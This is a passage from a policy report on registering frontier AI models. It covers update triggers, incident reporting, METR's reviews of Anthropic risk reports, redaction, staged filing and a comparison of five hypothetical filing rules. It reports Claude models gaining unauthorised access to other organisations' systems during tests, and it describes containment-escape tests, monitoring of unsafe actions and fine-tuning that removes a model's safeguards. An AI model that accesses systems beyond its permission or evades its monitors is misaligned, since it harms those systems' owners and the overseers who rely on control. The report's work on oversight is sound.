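Under EU rules, OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its reports on its most capable models need updating. Blockport adds that OpenAI must revise a report if further training changes a model's capabilities or if connecting the model to new software increases the risk. A registration file could use the same triggers and add wider access, a failed safeguard, stolen weights and serious incidents. It could also expire after six months unless the developer renewed it, to prevent old files from staying valid for years, as they can under REACH.

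A duty to report incidents works only if the company looks for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered transcripts that the search had missed. They included an incident from January involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

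Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts. Software picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found no other incidents as serious. The deadline for reporting an incident has to run from its discovery, since a company can't report an incident it hasn't found. But the law would also need to require regular searches, or a company could avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them.

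### What can an outside reader confirm?

METR's October review of the August report is a good test of how much someone can learn from a file alone. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. They judged the risk to be low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They did not think the safeguards or alignment training justified the same confidence, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

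Readers can therefore check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and they can find mistakes. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report in May, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, but it would probably have disagreed based on the original report alone.

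But a reader cannot tell from a document whether the monitoring works as described or whether the company has left anything out. In one earlier review, METR had to assume that Anthropic was answering many of its questions in good faith, and it warned that its methods would not work against a developer trying to deceive it. A regulator would need the power to inspect systems, question staff and choose its own sample of records.

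The public can confirm still less. METR had far more access when it assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This concern is legitimate, because a file full of training methods would be valuable to a rival.

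Redaction can also change the impression a reader gets. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares the two versions of the August report. The public version said that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that research was 1.97 times as fast. If a legal duty began at a factor of two, the public version would suggest that Anthropic was clearly below the threshold when the private version shows it was too close to call.

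METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) likewise agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The regulator should therefore receive the full file, and the public version should mark what the developer removed and whether it affects the conclusions. METR's agreement with Anthropic already lets METR disclose this.

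### When should the file be due?

In November OpenAI described a safety process with three stages: research, use by staff and release to outsiders. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* calls this "defense in depth", meaning several layers of protection. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a review before moving to the next stage.

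During research, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and has teams of models try to escape from their isolated environments. Before staff can use a model outside the research environment, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors detect unsafe actions. Before public release, the company runs more tests, examines alerts from internal use and brings in outside testers.

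A registration file could follow the same stages. The developer would submit the identity section and its containment plan before training, add test results and monitoring arrangements before staff use the model, and complete the file before release. OpenAI's reviews are internal, so the company can change its standards or overrule a finding. If the law required a file, the regulator could at least see when the company had done so.

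A file due only at release would come too late. On 15 July 2026 Anthropic's most capable model was one it used only internally, so a release rule would have required no file for it. But a file completed before staff use would lack important evidence. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that, during limited internal use, failed in new ways that existing tests had missed. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests and improved its monitoring before letting staff use the model again.

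Some evidence appears only after release. In its March review of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) said it was more confident partly because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A regulator reading a file before release would not have that record, so it would have to demand stronger evidence or accept more uncertainty. It could also limit the first release to a small group.

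Filing by stages still treats each model separately, although many of a developer's models share the same monitoring, security and staff. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for misalignment risk than assessments of single models at release. A developer could therefore file one volume on the whole company every six months and a shorter one for each model, which it would update at every stage.

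A regulator could manage the reading. Anthropic's August report covered about half a year in 186 pages. If ten developers each filed a company volume of that length twice a year, the regulator would receive about 3,700 pages a year, plus the model volumes. Checking the evidence behind the filings would take far longer than reading them.

### One model under five rules

What the law regulates determines which of these files a developer must submit. The comparison below is this report's own analysis of simplified rules, not of any law in force.

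Suppose a developer that spends $2 billion a year on frontier AI trains a large model with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, using only published methods. Its staff use the model, and then the developer sells access through an API. Next, the developer trains a smaller model on the large model's answers, using 5 × 10^23 FLOP in total, and publishes the smaller model's weights. An outsider removes the smaller model's safeguards by fine-tuning it with 10^21 FLOP, then posts the result online.

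The assumed rules are:

- **Algorithms:** A company files when it adopts an unpublished method that at least halves the compute a model needs.
- **Training runs:** Whoever trains a model files before starting work that will take it above 10^25 FLOP. Someone who modifies another company's model files only if they add at least a third of its original compute. The compute that trained a teacher does not count towards its student.
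- **Weights:** Whoever makes a model above 10^25 FLOP files for its weights. So does anyone who makes a new model by changing those weights.
- **Deployments:** Whoever offers a general-purpose model to outsiders files first, whatever its size.
- **Developers:** A company that spends more than $1 billion a year on frontier AI keeps a company file and updates it at each of the steps below.

| Step | Algorithms | Training runs | Weights | Deployments | Developers |
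|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the large model | No file | Developer files | Developer files | No file | Developer updates |
| Use by staff | No file | No new file | No new file | No file | Developer updates |
| Sale through the API | No file | No new file | No new file | Developer files | Developer updates |
| Distillation into the smaller model | No file | No file | No file | No file | Developer updates |
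| Publication of the smaller model | No file | No file | No file | Developer files | Developer updates |
| Fine-tuning and posting by the outsider | No file | No file | No file | Outsider files | No file |

The rules on training runs and the rules on weights both start by requiring a file, but at different times. The developer files for a run in advance, because it knows from its plans that the run will cross the threshold. It files for the weights only once they have crossed it. If pre-training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, that does not happen until more than half of the later training is complete. A thief who stole the base model before then would have a nearly complete frontier model that was not yet in the weights register.

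Neither rule covers the smaller model, because it has its own weights and its training used a twentieth of the compute threshold. If the law also counted the teacher's compute, the smaller model's total would be about 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP and the developer would have to file for its training run.

If the developer publishes the large model instead and the outsider fine-tunes it, the outsider would have to file under the weights rule, because the new model comes directly from registered weights. The training-run rule would still not apply, since the outsider would have used only about 1/3,600 of the compute needed to count as a new provider.

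The deployment rule covers the outsider in either case, but regulators could not enforce it in practice if the outsider is anonymous or abroad. The rule would also require files from thousands of harmless hobbyists who post modified models. If the outsider kept the modified version of the smaller model private, none of the five rules would require a file for it.

The developer rule depends entirely on the company's spending. If the developer spent $800 million a year instead of $2 billion, it would have no company file to update, but the other four columns would stay the same. The algorithm rule requires nothing here because the developer used published methods. The developer would have had to file before training if it had used a secret method that halved the compute and already knew how much the method saved.

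Even an honest outsider would have trouble completing a file. The outsider could cite the developer's file for the smaller model's training data, but not for its safety tests, because the developer ran those tests before the outsider removed the safeguards.
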